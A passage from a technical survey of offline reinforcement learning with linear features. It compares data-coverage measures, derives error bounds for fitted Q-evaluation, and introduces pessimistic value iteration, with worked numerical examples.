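For the error vector Δ = ŵ − w of a regression, the inequality means that the mean squared error can grow by at most a factor of C when the distribution changes from the behaviour policy's to the target policy's. When Σ_b is invertible, C is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_b^{−1/2}Σ_πΣ_b^{−1/2}. Unlike κ, C stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features.

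If every density ratio is at most R, then Σ_π ⪯ RΣ_b, because both matrices are sums of the same terms φφᵀ with different weights, so C ≤ R. Since ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, we also have Σ_π ⪯ I ⪯ Σ_b/κ, so C ≤ 1/κ for every policy. Either bound can be very loose. In the example with the unseen pair, the density ratio is infinite but C = 2. If the data and the target policy both visit only e₁, κ = 0 but C = 1.

With one-hot features, C equals the density ratio, so in the running example C is 5 for the even split and about 1.11 for the policy that always takes e₁.

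*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) adapts C to data in which people compare two trajectories instead of recording rewards. Comparisons give information only about differences between feature vectors, so both covariance matrices use those differences. For example, comparisons between e₁ and e₂ cover the direction (1,−1) but not (1,1), and this is enough to decide which of the two is better.

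### The expected elliptical norm

The bound of Jin, Yang and Wang for policy learning contains E_π[‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}], the elliptical norm averaged over the state-action pairs that the best policy visits. To turn C into a bound on this quantity, start with the fact that the mean of a random variable is at most the square root of its mean square:

E_π[‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}] ≤ √(E_π[φᵀΛ⁻¹φ]) = √tr(Σ_πΛ⁻¹).

The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues of M = Λ^{−1/2}Σ_πΛ^{−1/2}. Because Σ_π ⪯ C·Σ_b ⪯ (C/K)·Λ, every eigenvalue of M is at most C/K. There are d of them, so

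E_π[‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}] ≤ √(dC/K).

If the target policy's feature vectors span only r dimensions, Σ_π has rank r, so M has only r nonzero eigenvalues and the bound falls to √(rC/K). With d = 100, K = 10,000 and C = 1, the bound is 0.1 for a policy whose features span all 100 dimensions and 0.02 for one whose features span four. Including C and r, the two rates in the first section become d^{3/2}H²√(C/K) in general and dH²√(rC/K) for a policy of rank r.

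For the even split in the running example, the expected norm is

½·(1/√91) + ½·(1/√11) ≈ 0.203,

the trace bound is √(0.5/91 + 0.5/11) ≈ 0.226, and √(dC/K) is √(2·5/100) ≈ 0.316. Most of the loss comes from the last step, which treats both directions as if the data covered them as badly as e₂. For the policy that always takes e₁, r = 1 and all three are about 0.105.

*Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues, 2023) compares the squared versions, with Σ_b in place of Λ, and shows that E_π[φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ] lies between C and dC. Here it is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 ≈ 5.56, which is near the lower end. A rate stated in terms of E_π[φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ] may therefore contain a factor of d that would be explicit in a rate stated in terms of C.

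### The norm of the mean feature

Policy evaluation needs only the average value of the target policy, and for this average some errors cancel. If Δ is the error in the weights, the error in the average value is

E_π[φᵀΔ] = (E_π[φ])ᵀΔ,

which depends on the target policy only through its mean feature vector. The appropriate measure is then ‖E_π[φ]‖_{Λ⁻¹}. Jensen's inequality makes it the smallest of the elliptical measures: a norm is a convex function, so the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. Gabbianelli and colleagues give the exact difference for the squares. The squared norm of the mean equals the mean squared norm minus the variance of Λ^{−1/2}φ. In the running example the mean feature is (½, ½), with norm

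√(0.25/91 + 0.25/11) ≈ 0.160,

against 0.203 for the expected norm.

A simplified form of an example by Golowich and Moitra has a much larger gap. At the last step, every state offers two actions, with features (1,1)/√2 and (−1,1)/√2, but all 100 recorded vectors at that step equal (0,1). With λ = 1, Λ = diag(1, 101). Each action has an elliptical norm of about 0.71, and C is infinite because the data contains no information about the first weight. If the target policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, its mean feature is (0,1)/√2, which has a norm of about 0.07. The policy's value depends only on the second weight, which the data determines well, so one can estimate it accurately without knowing either action's expected reward.

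The mean feature also does better than the expected norm in its dependence on d. Since a variance is never negative, E_π[φ]E_π[φ]ᵀ ⪯ Σ_π ⪯ (C/K)·Λ, and this is equivalent to

‖E_π[φ]‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ √(C/K),

with no factor of d at all. If the target policy is the behaviour policy itself, for example, then C = 1 and the norm is at most 1/√K. This makes sense, because averaging the recorded returns would already give an error of order 1/√K whatever the dimension. The chain of inequalities that Gabbianelli and colleagues print, which passes through the expected norm, gives only √(dC/K) for the same quantity.

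Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, arrived at the mean feature from a different direction. They started with the χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and restricted it to a class 𝒬 of functions:

1 + χ²_𝒬 = the largest value of (E_π[f])² / E_b[f²] over all f in 𝒬.

If 𝒬 contains every function, this is the ordinary χ² divergence, which is infinite whenever the target policy visits something that the data lacks. If 𝒬 contains only the linear functions f = φᵀw, maximising over w gives

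1 + χ²_𝒬 = E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ E_π[φ],

the squared norm of the mean feature with the population covariance. For the even split it is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 ≈ 2.78. Duan and Wang assume that the class includes the constant functions, which keeps the divergence from going below zero. They also pool the data from all steps into one matrix, which is possible when the dynamics do not change from step to step, and they weight the target policy's state-action pair at each step by the number of rewards from that step to the end, since the regression error there can grow with that number.

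Several policy-learning algorithms have guarantees in terms of the mean feature, although their definitions differ in detail. The algorithm of Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill was an early one. Golowich and Moitra use the same measure, which they consider essentially the weakest coverage assumption in the literature, but they multiply Λ_h⁻¹ by the total number of transitions over all steps. With KH transitions, each of their terms is √H times √(1 + χ²_𝒬).

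*Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (Neu and Okolo, 2024) treats infinite-horizon problems, where a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, and averages the features over the whole future with the same weights. Its algorithm needs no advance estimate of how good the coverage is, but the error bound grows with the square of the norm instead of the norm itself. The sample size needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with the fourth power of the norm, not the second power given in the paper's discussion.

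A stricter version of the measure squares the inverse matrix. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds E_π[φ]ᵀΣ_b⁻²E_π[φ], and so do Gabbianelli and colleagues when they do not know Σ_b. For the even split, this is about 25.3 instead of 2.78. It is never smaller than the version with Σ_b⁻¹, because no eigenvalue of Σ_b exceeds 1, and it can be larger by a factor of up to 1/κ. It also depends on the scale of the features, so halving every feature vector multiplies it by four. Gabbianelli and colleagues equate the stricter version with 1 + χ² in the tabular case, but it is the version with Σ_b⁻¹ that equals 1 + χ².

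### The order of the measures

For any target policy whose Σ_π has rank r, the results combine into

‖E_π[φ]‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ E_π[‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}] ≤ √tr(Σ_πΛ⁻¹) ≤ √(rC/K) ≤ √(dC/K),

where C is at most 1/κ and at most the density ratio of the policy. The next table gives the conversion for each population measure.

| Measure | Bound on the expected norm | Bound on the norm of the mean feature |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue κ | 1/√(κK), at least √(d/K) | 1/√(κK), at least √(d/K) |
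| Density ratio R of the policy | √(rR/K) | √(R/K) |
| Relative condition number C | √(rC/K) | √(C/K) |
| Restricted divergence χ²_𝒬 | none beyond 1/√λ | √((1 + χ²_𝒬)/K) |

All the measures in the left column except the density ratio can indicate good coverage even when density ratios are infinite. The measures take the following values in the running example.

| Measure | Even split | Always e₁ | Always e₂ |
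|---|---|---|---|
| κ (the same for all policies) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Density ratio of the policy | 5 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Relative condition number C | 5 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1 + χ²_𝒬 | 2.78 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Norm of the mean feature | 0.160 | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| Expected norm | 0.203 | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| √tr(Σ_πΛ⁻¹) | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| √(rC/K) | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.316 |

### Estimating coverage from the data

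An analyst who knows the target policy and the initial state distribution can compute every elliptical measure at the first step. At later steps, the state distribution under the target policy depends on the unknown dynamics, so Duan and Wang estimate the mean feature by regression. If the backup of every linear function is linear, there is a matrix M with E[φ(s′,a′)ᵀ | s,a] = φ(s,a)ᵀM, where a′ is the target policy's action at s′. A ridge regression of the next feature vectors on the current ones estimates M, and multiplying the mean feature at one step by this estimate gives an estimate of the mean feature at the next step.

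Estimating the expected norm and C requires a stronger assumption than Bellman completeness. They are based on the means of ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} and φφᵀ, two functions that are not linear in φ, and Bellman completeness does not constrain the backups of such functions. In a linear MDP, the backup of any function of the state is linear in φ, so regression works here too. For example, one can estimate the expected norm by treating ‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} as a reward and evaluating the target policy on it.

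These estimates tend to be too optimistic where coverage is poor. Suppose the features are one-hot and at the first step the target policy has a 20% chance of visiting a state-action pair that never occurs in the data. The ridge estimate of M has a row of zeros for this pair, so the estimated mean features at the second step sum to 0.8 instead of 1, and the norms at later steps are too small. The missing coverage still shows up in the first step's mean-feature norm, which is at least 0.2/√λ, but the sum of the norms over all steps can be much too small.

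In policy learning the best policy is unknown, so an analyst cannot compute its coverage, but can compute the coverage of a particular candidate policy and the elliptical norm of any single state-action pair, which the penalties in a later section use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores (the squared elliptical norm, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) before deploying a policy, and not deploying it if coverage is poor.

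### Coverage notions from 2024 to 2026

The ridge term keeps elliptical norms finite, but the other measures can become infinite because of a component of the target policy that hardly matters. If the best policy takes an unrecorded action in one episode out of a thousand, a policy that copies it everywhere else loses at most H/1000. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this with a tolerance ε. Their measure C(π;ε) is the smallest C that satisfies

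(E_π[g])² ≤ C·E_b[g²] + ε

for every difference g between two functions in the class. With ε = 0 and linear functions, it equals 1 + χ²_𝒬. With ε > 0, it can be finite when χ²_𝒬 is infinite.

The tolerance adds more error than the Hε term in the theorems, because an ε in an inequality between squares allows an error of √ε. In a one-step example with values in [−1,1], all the data is on e₁, which has reward ½, and the target policy takes e₂ with probability p = √ε/3. Then C(π;ε) is at most 1.8, but the data cannot determine whether e₂ has reward 0 or 1. If the reward is 1, an algorithm that avoids e₂ loses p/2 against the target policy. If it is 0, an algorithm that takes e₂ about as often as the target policy loses about as much against always taking e₁. With the theorems' choice of ε = 1/√K, the unavoidable loss is of order K^{−1/4}. A tolerance of order 1/K avoids this and keeps the 1/√K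 rate.

Other work measures coverage by how much larger the error of a candidate model of the environment can be on the target policy's states than on the recorded ones. Robust concentrability takes the worst case over models consistent with the data, and it never exceeds the density ratio if the true model is among the candidates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the worst case with a Bayesian posterior over models. This measure is never larger than the robust one, and it can be strictly smaller when the data leaves out some state-action pairs. However, it depends on the prior as well as on the data and the policy.

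It can also help to know how good coverage could have been. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines coverability as the smallest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could attain. Jiang and Xie stress that it depends only on the decision process and the class of policies. In the running example, an even split of the samples would give an all-policy concentrability of 2, while the actual dataset has 10.

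*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) defines a version for features, which is the largest squared norm of the mean feature over all policies, minimised over the data distribution. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on optimal experimental design implies that this minimum is at most d. Someone who can choose how to collect the data can therefore guarantee a mean-feature norm of about √(d/K) for all policies at once. In the running example, the squared measure is 2 for the best design and 10 for the actual data, so the actual data needs five times as many episodes to give the same norm for the worst-case policy.

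## Evaluating a fixed policy over many steps

The norm of the mean feature measures how well the data covers a target policy at one step. Evaluating the policy over a whole episode takes one regression per step, each using the result from the following step. Errors therefore pass backwards, and the size of the final error depends on whether they grow along the way.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation runs a ridge regression at each step of the episode, starting from the last step and working back to the first. Let φ^π(s) be the average of φ(s,a) over the actions that the target policy π takes in state s. Let ν_1 be the average of φ^π(s_1) over the initial state distribution, which we assume is known.

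1. Set ŵ_{H+1} = 0.
2. For h = H, H−1, …, 1, give every recorded transition the response y_i = r_i + φ^π(s′_i)ᵀŵ_{h+1} and compute ŵ_h = Λ_h⁻¹Σ_i φ_i y_i.
3. Return v̂ = ν_1ᵀŵ_1.

The response averages over the target policy's own actions in s′_i, so the algorithm does not need to know the behaviour policy.

Because the response is linear in ŵ_{h+1}, each regression splits into two parts:

ŵ_h = R̂_h + M̂_h ŵ_{h+1}, with R̂_h = Λ_h⁻¹Σ_i φ_i r_i and M̂_h = Λ_h⁻¹Σ_i φ_i φ^π(s′_i)ᵀ.

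R̂_h predicts the reward from the current features, and the d×d matrix M̂_h predicts the next features. Together they form a linear model of the process. Duan and Wang prove that evaluating the policy inside this model gives exactly the same number as fitted Q-evaluation. The model starts from ν̂_1 = ν_1, moves forward by ν̂_{h+1}ᵀ = ν̂_hᵀM̂_h, and adds up the predicted rewards:

v̂ = Σ_h ν̂_hᵀR̂_h = Σ_h Σ_i (ν̂_hᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ_i)·r_i.

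The transition probabilities that this model implies can be negative, but the algorithm only uses averages of features, so this does no harm.

The last expression is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards. In the tabular case with λ = 0, the weight of a reward is the estimated probability that π visits that state-action pair at step h, divided by the number of times the pair occurs in the data. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) computes the weights directly, working forward from step 1. At each step, it picks the smallest weights that make the weighted recorded features match those of the target policy's actions in the same states. For linear features without a ridge term, the result is again the fitted Q-evaluation estimate.

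### How one step's error reaches the start

Let w_h be the true weights, so that Q_h^π = φᵀw_h. Subtracting them from the recursion gives

ŵ_h − w_h = Δ_h + M̂_h(ŵ_{h+1} − w_{h+1}), with Δ_h = R̂_h + M̂_h w_{h+1} − w_h.

Δ_h is the error that the regression at step h would make if its responses contained the true next value instead of an estimate. It has the same two parts as in a one-step problem, Δ_h = Λ_h⁻¹Σ_i φ_iε_i − λΛ_h⁻¹w_h, where the noise is now

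ε_i = r_i + V_{h+1}^π(s′_i) − Q_h^π(s_i,a_i).

Applying the recursion repeatedly from step 1 and multiplying by ν_1 gives an exact formula for the total error:

v̂ − v = Σ_h ν̂_hᵀΔ_h.

Each regression error thus counts only in a single direction ν̂_h, the model's estimate of the target policy's mean feature at that step.

The formula also deals with the fact that the responses contain values estimated from the same data. The noise ε_i involves only the true value function, so the dependence on the data is now in the direction ν̂_h. Suppose that each step has its own regression and that a fixed behaviour policy produced independent episodes. Then ν̂_h and Λ_h depend only on what happened up to the actions at step h, while the noise ε_i comes afterwards. We can therefore treat the direction and the features as fixed and use the narrow bound for one fixed direction. Given the state and action,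 ε_i lies in an interval of length H−h+1, so with probability at least 1 − δ the noise contributes at most

√(log(2H/δ)/2) · Σ_h (H−h+1)·‖ν̂_h‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

The ridge term adds at most λ‖w_h‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}‖ν̂_h‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} per step.

Li and Jiang prove a bound of this kind for general function classes, with H in place of H−h+1 and a constant twice as large. The dimension d does not appear in the bound, which needs no minimum sample size and requires only that the class contain Q^π. An analyst can compute the bound from the data. Like the fixed-design bounds for a single regression, it does not hold for adaptive data.

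### Why the errors add under Bellman completeness

This bound holds even when the estimate is useless, because it does not require ν̂_h to be small. Suppose d = 1, every recorded pair has the feature ½, and the target policy's action in every next state has the feature 1. The regression estimates that the feature doubles at each step, so M̂_h ≈ 2 and ν̂_h grows like 2^h. At H = 20, an error at the last step grows by a factor of about half a million by the time it reaches the first step.

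Bellman completeness for the target policy rules out this doubling, because the doubling would have to hold for every state-action pair. A pair with feature 1 would then need a next feature of 2, but features never exceed 1. In general, completeness means that there is a true matrix M_h with E[φ^π(s′)ᵀ | s,a] = φ(s,a)ᵀM_h for every state-action pair. The product φᵀM_1⋯M_{h−1}w is then the expected value of a linear function h−1 steps later, which cannot exceed the function's maximum. Errors therefore do not grow as they pass back to the start, and the total error is a sum of H terms.

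Errors can stay small in some problems even without completeness. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the data must then cover the features that the best-fitting linear model predicts, which can differ from the policy's true mean features. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) instead reweights the regression. A later section discusses evaluation under these weaker assumptions.

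Even with completeness, M̂_h has estimation error. If its relative error is α, the product of h such matrices can be off by a factor of (1+α)^h, which stays bounded if α ≤ 1/H. Since α is of order √(d/K), this holds when K ≥ dH², or N ≥ dH³, up to constants and logarithms. This is the burn-in condition in the theorem below.

### The theorem of Duan and Wang

Duan and Wang pool all N = KH transitions into one regression, as described in the previous section. Their theorem assumes Bellman completeness for π, independent episodes, a class that includes the constant functions, and φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ ≤ C₁d for every feature vector, where Σ_b is the average covariance over the steps. Let ν_h be the target policy's true mean feature at step h. Above the burn-in and for a small enough λ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

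|v̂ − v| ≤ Σ_h (H−h+1)·√(ν_hᵀΣ_b⁻¹ν_h)·√(log(12/δ)/(2N)) + c₂·log(12dH/δ)·dH^{3.5}/N.

Each ν_hᵀΣ_b⁻¹ν_h equals 1 + χ²_𝒬 for step h, where χ²_𝒬 is the divergence restricted to linear functions. The weights H−h+1 add up to about H²/2, so the usual summary is

error ≈ H²·√((1 + χ²_𝒬)/N).

One factor of H comes from the range of the noise, since the random next state can change the value by almost H. The other comes from adding up the errors over H steps, which can all have the same sign because the same pooled noise enters at every step.

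The second term comes from replacing the estimated direction ν̂_h with the true ν_h. Their relative difference is about hα, with α of order √(dH/N) = √(d/K). This difference multiplies a regression error of order (H−h+1)√(d/N), which contains √d because ν̂_h depends on the same noise and may point in any direction. Summing h(H−h+1) over the steps gives a factor of order H³, so the term is of order H³·√(dH/N)·√(d/N) = dH^{3.5}/N.

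This term matters at realistic sample sizes. With d = H = 10, δ = 0.05 and every constant in the theorem at its smallest possible value, the burn-in is about 18 million transitions. At that size the leading term is below 0.03, but the second term is about 1.05, where values range from 0 to 10. The second term falls below the leading term only after tens of billions of transitions. H²√((1+χ²_𝒬)/N) therefore gives the right rate for large N but is not a usable error bar.

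Another problem is that the burn-in depends on the condition number of Σ_b^{−1/2}Σ^πΣ_b^{−1/2}, where Σ^π is the long-run covariance of the vectors φ^π(s) under π. These vectors are averages over actions, so a tabular problem has only S of them, and Σ^π has rank at most S, while d = SA. The condition number and the burn-in are therefore infinite for every tabular problem with more than one action. The same proof works with the covariance of φ(s,a) instead, which makes both finite for policies that keep visiting every state-action pair, but not for deterministic policies.

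### Where the dimension went

The leading term has no explicit factor of d, but χ²_𝒬 can contain one. If the target policy is the behaviour policy and the state distribution does not change over time, then 1 + χ²_𝒬 = 1 whatever the dimension. If instead the data is spread evenly over d one-hot features and the target policy always visits the same one, only one sample in d is informative and 1 + χ²_𝒬 = d. More generally, the average of φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ over the data is d, so 1 + χ²_𝒬 is about d for a policy that keeps returning to one typical recorded pair. By Jensen's inequality and the assumption on φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ, 1 + χ²_𝒬 is at most C₁d for any policy.

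The error is therefore between about H²/√N and H²√(C₁d/N). The policy-learning rate in the first section, d^{3/2}H²/√K, has a higher power of d partly because its confidence radius must hold for every direction at once.

### The lower bound

Duan and Wang also prove that no estimator can improve the leading term by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For N large enough, every estimator has an error of at least

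(√c/24)·‖Σ_h (H−h)ν_h‖_{Σ_b⁻¹}/√N

with probability at least 1/6, either on the given process or on one very close to it. The upper bound has the same form, with the norm of the weighted sum in place of the sum of norms, if the dynamics change over time or if φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ′ ≥ 0 for all pairs of feature vectors, as in the tabular case.

The proof moves a little probability from low-value to high-value next states, by an amount proportional to φᵀx for some vector x. This change cannot be detected from the data if xᵀΣ_bx is at most of order 1/N, but it shifts the policy's value by about Σ_h (H−h)ν_hᵀx. The norm in the bound is the largest shift in value that can go undetected.

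The theorem requires two kinds of states, one worth at least ¾ of the maximum remaining reward under π and the other at most ¼. At each step, the behaviour policy must move to each kind with probability at least c through a draw that does not depend on the current state. For long horizons, the behaviour policy therefore cannot be π. If it were, the next state would be independent of the current one with probability at least 2c per step, so the values of two states could differ by at most 1/(2c), while the theorem requires a difference of about H/2.

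The factor H² is therefore not always necessary. For finitely many states and actions, Yin and colleagues give a mean squared error of order H²τ_sτ_a/K, where τ_s and τ_a bound the density ratios for states and actions. The bound uses the fact that the conditional variances along an episode sum to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². Bounding each of the H variances by H² separately would give H³. Their estimator is the tabular version of fitted Q-evaluation. Even when the target policy is the behaviour policy, it is more accurate than the average of the recorded returns for large K, because it removes the noise from the random choice of actions. A later section uses the same fact about variances to sharpen bounds for policy learning.

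The lower bound assumes a large N, so it does not show that a burn-in of dH³ or a second term of dH^{3.5}/N is necessary.

### Converting between transitions and episodes

Some papers state their rates in terms of the number of transitions and others the number of episodes, often using the same letter n. Confusing the two changes the rate by a factor of √H. The rates below omit the coverage factor and logarithmic factors.

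| Setting | In episodes K | In transitions N = KH |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled regression, dynamics the same at every step | H^{3/2}/√K | H²/√N |
| One regression per step, bounding each step and adding | H²/√K | H^{5/2}/√N |
| One regression per step, adding the variances | H^{3/2}/√K | H²/√N |
| Finite states and actions, bounded density ratios | H/√K | H^{3/2}/√N |

Pooling across steps gives each regression H times as much data but does not improve the rate in the table. Separate regressions have larger errors, but their noise is uncorrelated across steps, so the variances add. A pooled regression reuses the same noise at all H steps, so the errors themselves add, which cancels the benefit of the extra data.

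Pooling does not reduce Duan and Wang's burn-in either. It remains K ≥ dH². Their proof allows the transitions within an episode to be strongly dependent. For example, if the process stays in one state for a whole episode, its H transitions provide little more coverage than a single transition.

The population version of Li and Jiang's bound belongs in the second row of the table. Under completeness, and with φᵀΣ_b⁻¹φ of order d, its burn-in is K of order d³H², and its second term is of order d^{3/2}H³/K. Its dependence on d is worse than in Duan and Wang's theorem, but the proof also covers nonlinear classes.

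### Confidence intervals

For large samples there is a simpler approach. According to Yin and colleagues, the error of fitted Q-evaluation is asymptotically normal under completeness and full coverage, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance. With one regression per step, replacing the unknown quantities with estimates gives the interval v̂ ± 1.96σ̂, where

σ̂² = Σ_h Σ_i (ν̂_hᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ_i)²·ε̂_i²

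and ε̂_i is the residual r_i + φ^π(s′_i)ᵀŵ_{h+1} − φ_iᵀŵ_h. With pooled data, the formula needs additional terms for the correlation between steps. The bootstrap avoids the formula: draw K episodes with replacement, rerun the algorithm, and use the spread of the results. It must resample whole episodes because transitions within an episode are dependent.

If the data is collected adaptively, the direction ν̂_h may depend on the noise, so the bound has to hold for all directions. Duan and Wang give a computable bound for this case, with a radius of order √d up to logarithmic factors. Applying the self-normalised radius β to each Δ_h in the exact error formula, with σ = (H−h+1)/2 and δ/H in place of δ, gives a tighter bound.

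The next table compares the widths for d = H = 10 with one-hot features, K = 10,000, N = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and the best possible coverage, ν_hᵀΣ_b⁻¹ν_h = 1 at every step. The adaptive bounds use pooled data and λ = 1, and the others use λ = 0.

| Method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Average of the recorded returns, Hoeffding's inequality (target = behaviour policy) | 0.14 |
| Normal approximation, largest possible noise variance | 0.19 |
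| Fixed-direction bound with the weights H−h+1 | 0.95 |
| Bound of Li and Jiang as printed | 3.8 |
| Adaptive data, self-normalised radius | 1.4 |
| Adaptive data, bound of Duan and Wang as printed | 33 |

The last bound exceeds the range of possible values. Its radius contains the product of two logarithms under a square root, whereas the self-normalised radius contains their sum. The fixed-direction bound is five times as wide as the normal approximation, mainly because it adds the errors of the ten steps instead of their variances.

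Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation have no finite-sample guarantee, and they can be far too narrow when coverage is poor. If the target policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data, the corresponding terms of σ̂² are zero, even though the error can be large.

### Nonlinear functions and discounted rewards

*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to functions f(θ, φ) that are smooth in a parameter vector θ, including some neural networks. The regressions no longer have a closed-form solution. But f is almost linear in θ near the true parameters, and its gradient with respect to θ replaces φ in the covariance matrix, the mean feature and the variance formula. The error is again asymptotically normal with the smallest possible variance, and the bootstrap still works.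 The theory assumes completeness and an exact solution to each regression, which training a neural network does not guarantee. In one table, the paper puts H² in front of the sum over all steps in Duan and Wang's linear bound, which makes the bound too large by a factor of order H, but the weights H−h+1 in its text are correct.

In infinite-horizon problems with discount factor γ, the recursion has a fixed point ŵ = (I − γM̂)⁻¹R̂, and 1/(1−γ) replaces H. The leading term becomes √((1 + χ²_𝒬)/N)/(1−γ)², again with a matching lower bound. Amortila and colleagues study the same estimator, known as LSTDQ, assuming only that Q^π is linear and that the relevant matrices are invertible. They prove two bounds. The first is for a single initial distribution and has no d in its leading term, but its burn-in may depend on d. The second holds for all initial distributions at once and at every sample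 size, with d + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ). Under completeness, the first bound uses the norm of the target policy's true mean feature, averaged over the discounted future, and the second uses an estimate of this norm computable from the data. For nonlinear classes, the error bounds for a related method, Bellman residual minimisation, still contain the size of the function class. It is an open question whether a bound for a single initial distribution can avoid it.

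## Learning a policy with a penalty for uncertainty

The narrow evaluation bounds hold for a target policy fixed before the data are seen. In policy learning, the algorithm uses the data to choose the policy with the highest estimated value. This tends to select a policy whose value is overestimated, so the estimate for the chosen policy is biased upwards, even if the estimate for each individual policy is unbiased.

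### A lucky arm

Jin, Yang and Wang illustrate the problem with a bandit, a decision process with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. The natural estimate of an arm's mean reward is the average of its recorded rewards, and the greedy rule is to choose the arm with the highest average. Averages over few trials vary the most, so arms with few trials are the most likely to have extreme averages.

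Suppose that one arm gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 and the data contains 1,000 trials of it. Twenty other arms give reward 1 with probability 0.5, and the data contains a single trial of each. With probability 1 − 2⁻²⁰, at least one of these single trials gave reward 1, so that arm's average is 1, above the good arm's average of about 0.8. The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, therefore loses 0.3 in expected reward on practically every dataset, and extra trials of the good arm do not help. Evaluating one arm chosen in advance avoids this problem, because the estimate from a single trial is very noisy but its error is zero on average.

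Overestimation grows with the length of the episode. Fitted Q-iteration, the policy-learning counterpart of fitted Q-evaluation, uses the response r_i + max_a Q̂_{h+1}(s′_i,a), so it selects the action with the highest estimate in every next state. If 20 actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by 1.87σ on average. The regression carries this excess into the estimates for the previous step, where taking another maximum adds to it.

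### Three sources of loss

Let Q̂_h be any estimates of the Q-function, let π̂ take the action with the largest Q̂_h in each state, and let V̂_h(s) be that largest value. The backup error

ι_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)] − Q̂_h(s,a)

is positive where Q̂_h is too low, given the estimate for the next step, and negative where it is too high. The difference between V̂_h and the true value of π̂ is −ι_h at the action of π̂, plus the expected difference at the next step. Adding this up from step 1 gives

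V̂_1 − V_1^π̂ = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h].

The same argument for the best policy π* gives V_1* − V̂_1, with an extra term because π* and π̂ may choose different actions. The sum of the two differences is the suboptimality of π̂:

V_1* − V_1^π̂ = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h,π*) − Q̂_h(s_h,π̂)].

The table lists Jin, Yang and Wang's names for the three sums and the value of each sum in the bandit with the lucky arm.

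| Sum | Name | Value in the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] | Spurious correlation | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] | Intrinsic uncertainty | about 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h,π*) − Q̂_h(s_h,π̂)] | Optimisation error | about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |

The optimisation error is never positive for a greedy policy. The intrinsic uncertainty is an average over the path of π*, which does not depend on the data, so in the bandit it is zero on average. The spurious correlation is an average over the path of π̂. It would also be zero on average in the bandit if π̂ and ι_h were independent, but both depend on the same noise.

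A large spurious correlation does not always cause a loss. In one of the paper's examples, all arms have the same mean, so the spurious correlation is the maximum of several Gaussian variables. Every arm is optimal, and the other two sums cancel the spurious correlation exactly. A loss occurs only when an arm that is overestimated by chance is chosen over a better one.

### Pessimistic value iteration

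Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm of Jin, Yang and Wang, lowers each estimate by a bound on its error before choosing an action. It sets V̂_{H+1} = 0 and repeats the following steps for h = H, H−1, …, 1.

1. Compute the matrix Λ_h from the K transitions at step h.
2. Fit the weights ŵ_h = Λ_h⁻¹Σ_i φ_i·(r_i + V̂_{h+1}(s′_i)).
3. Compute the penalty Γ_h(s,a) = β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.
4. Subtract it from the prediction: Q̄_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s,a).
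5. Truncate the result to the possible range: Q̂_h(s,a) = min{max{Q̄_h(s,a), 0}, H−h+1}.
6. Let π̂_h(s) be the action with the largest Q̂_h(s,a), and let V̂_h(s) be this largest value.

Apart from the penalty and the truncation, this algorithm is fitted Q-iteration with ridge regression. Under the Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, one more observation at φ would reduce the entropy of the weights by ½·log(1 + ‖φ‖²_{Λ⁻¹}), so the penalty is roughly proportional to the square root of this information gain.

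The matrix computations take on the order of H(d³ + KAd²) operations, because step 2 computes the penalised value of every action in every recorded next state. This is slow when there are many actions, unless the maximum over actions has a closed form.

In the lucky-arm bandit, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 21 arms at once with δ = 0.05 gives a penalty of 1.84 for an arm tried once and 0.06 for an arm tried 1,000 times. After subtracting the penalty, the estimate for every rarely tried arm is below zero and the estimate for the good arm is about 0.74, so the pessimistic rule chooses the good arm.

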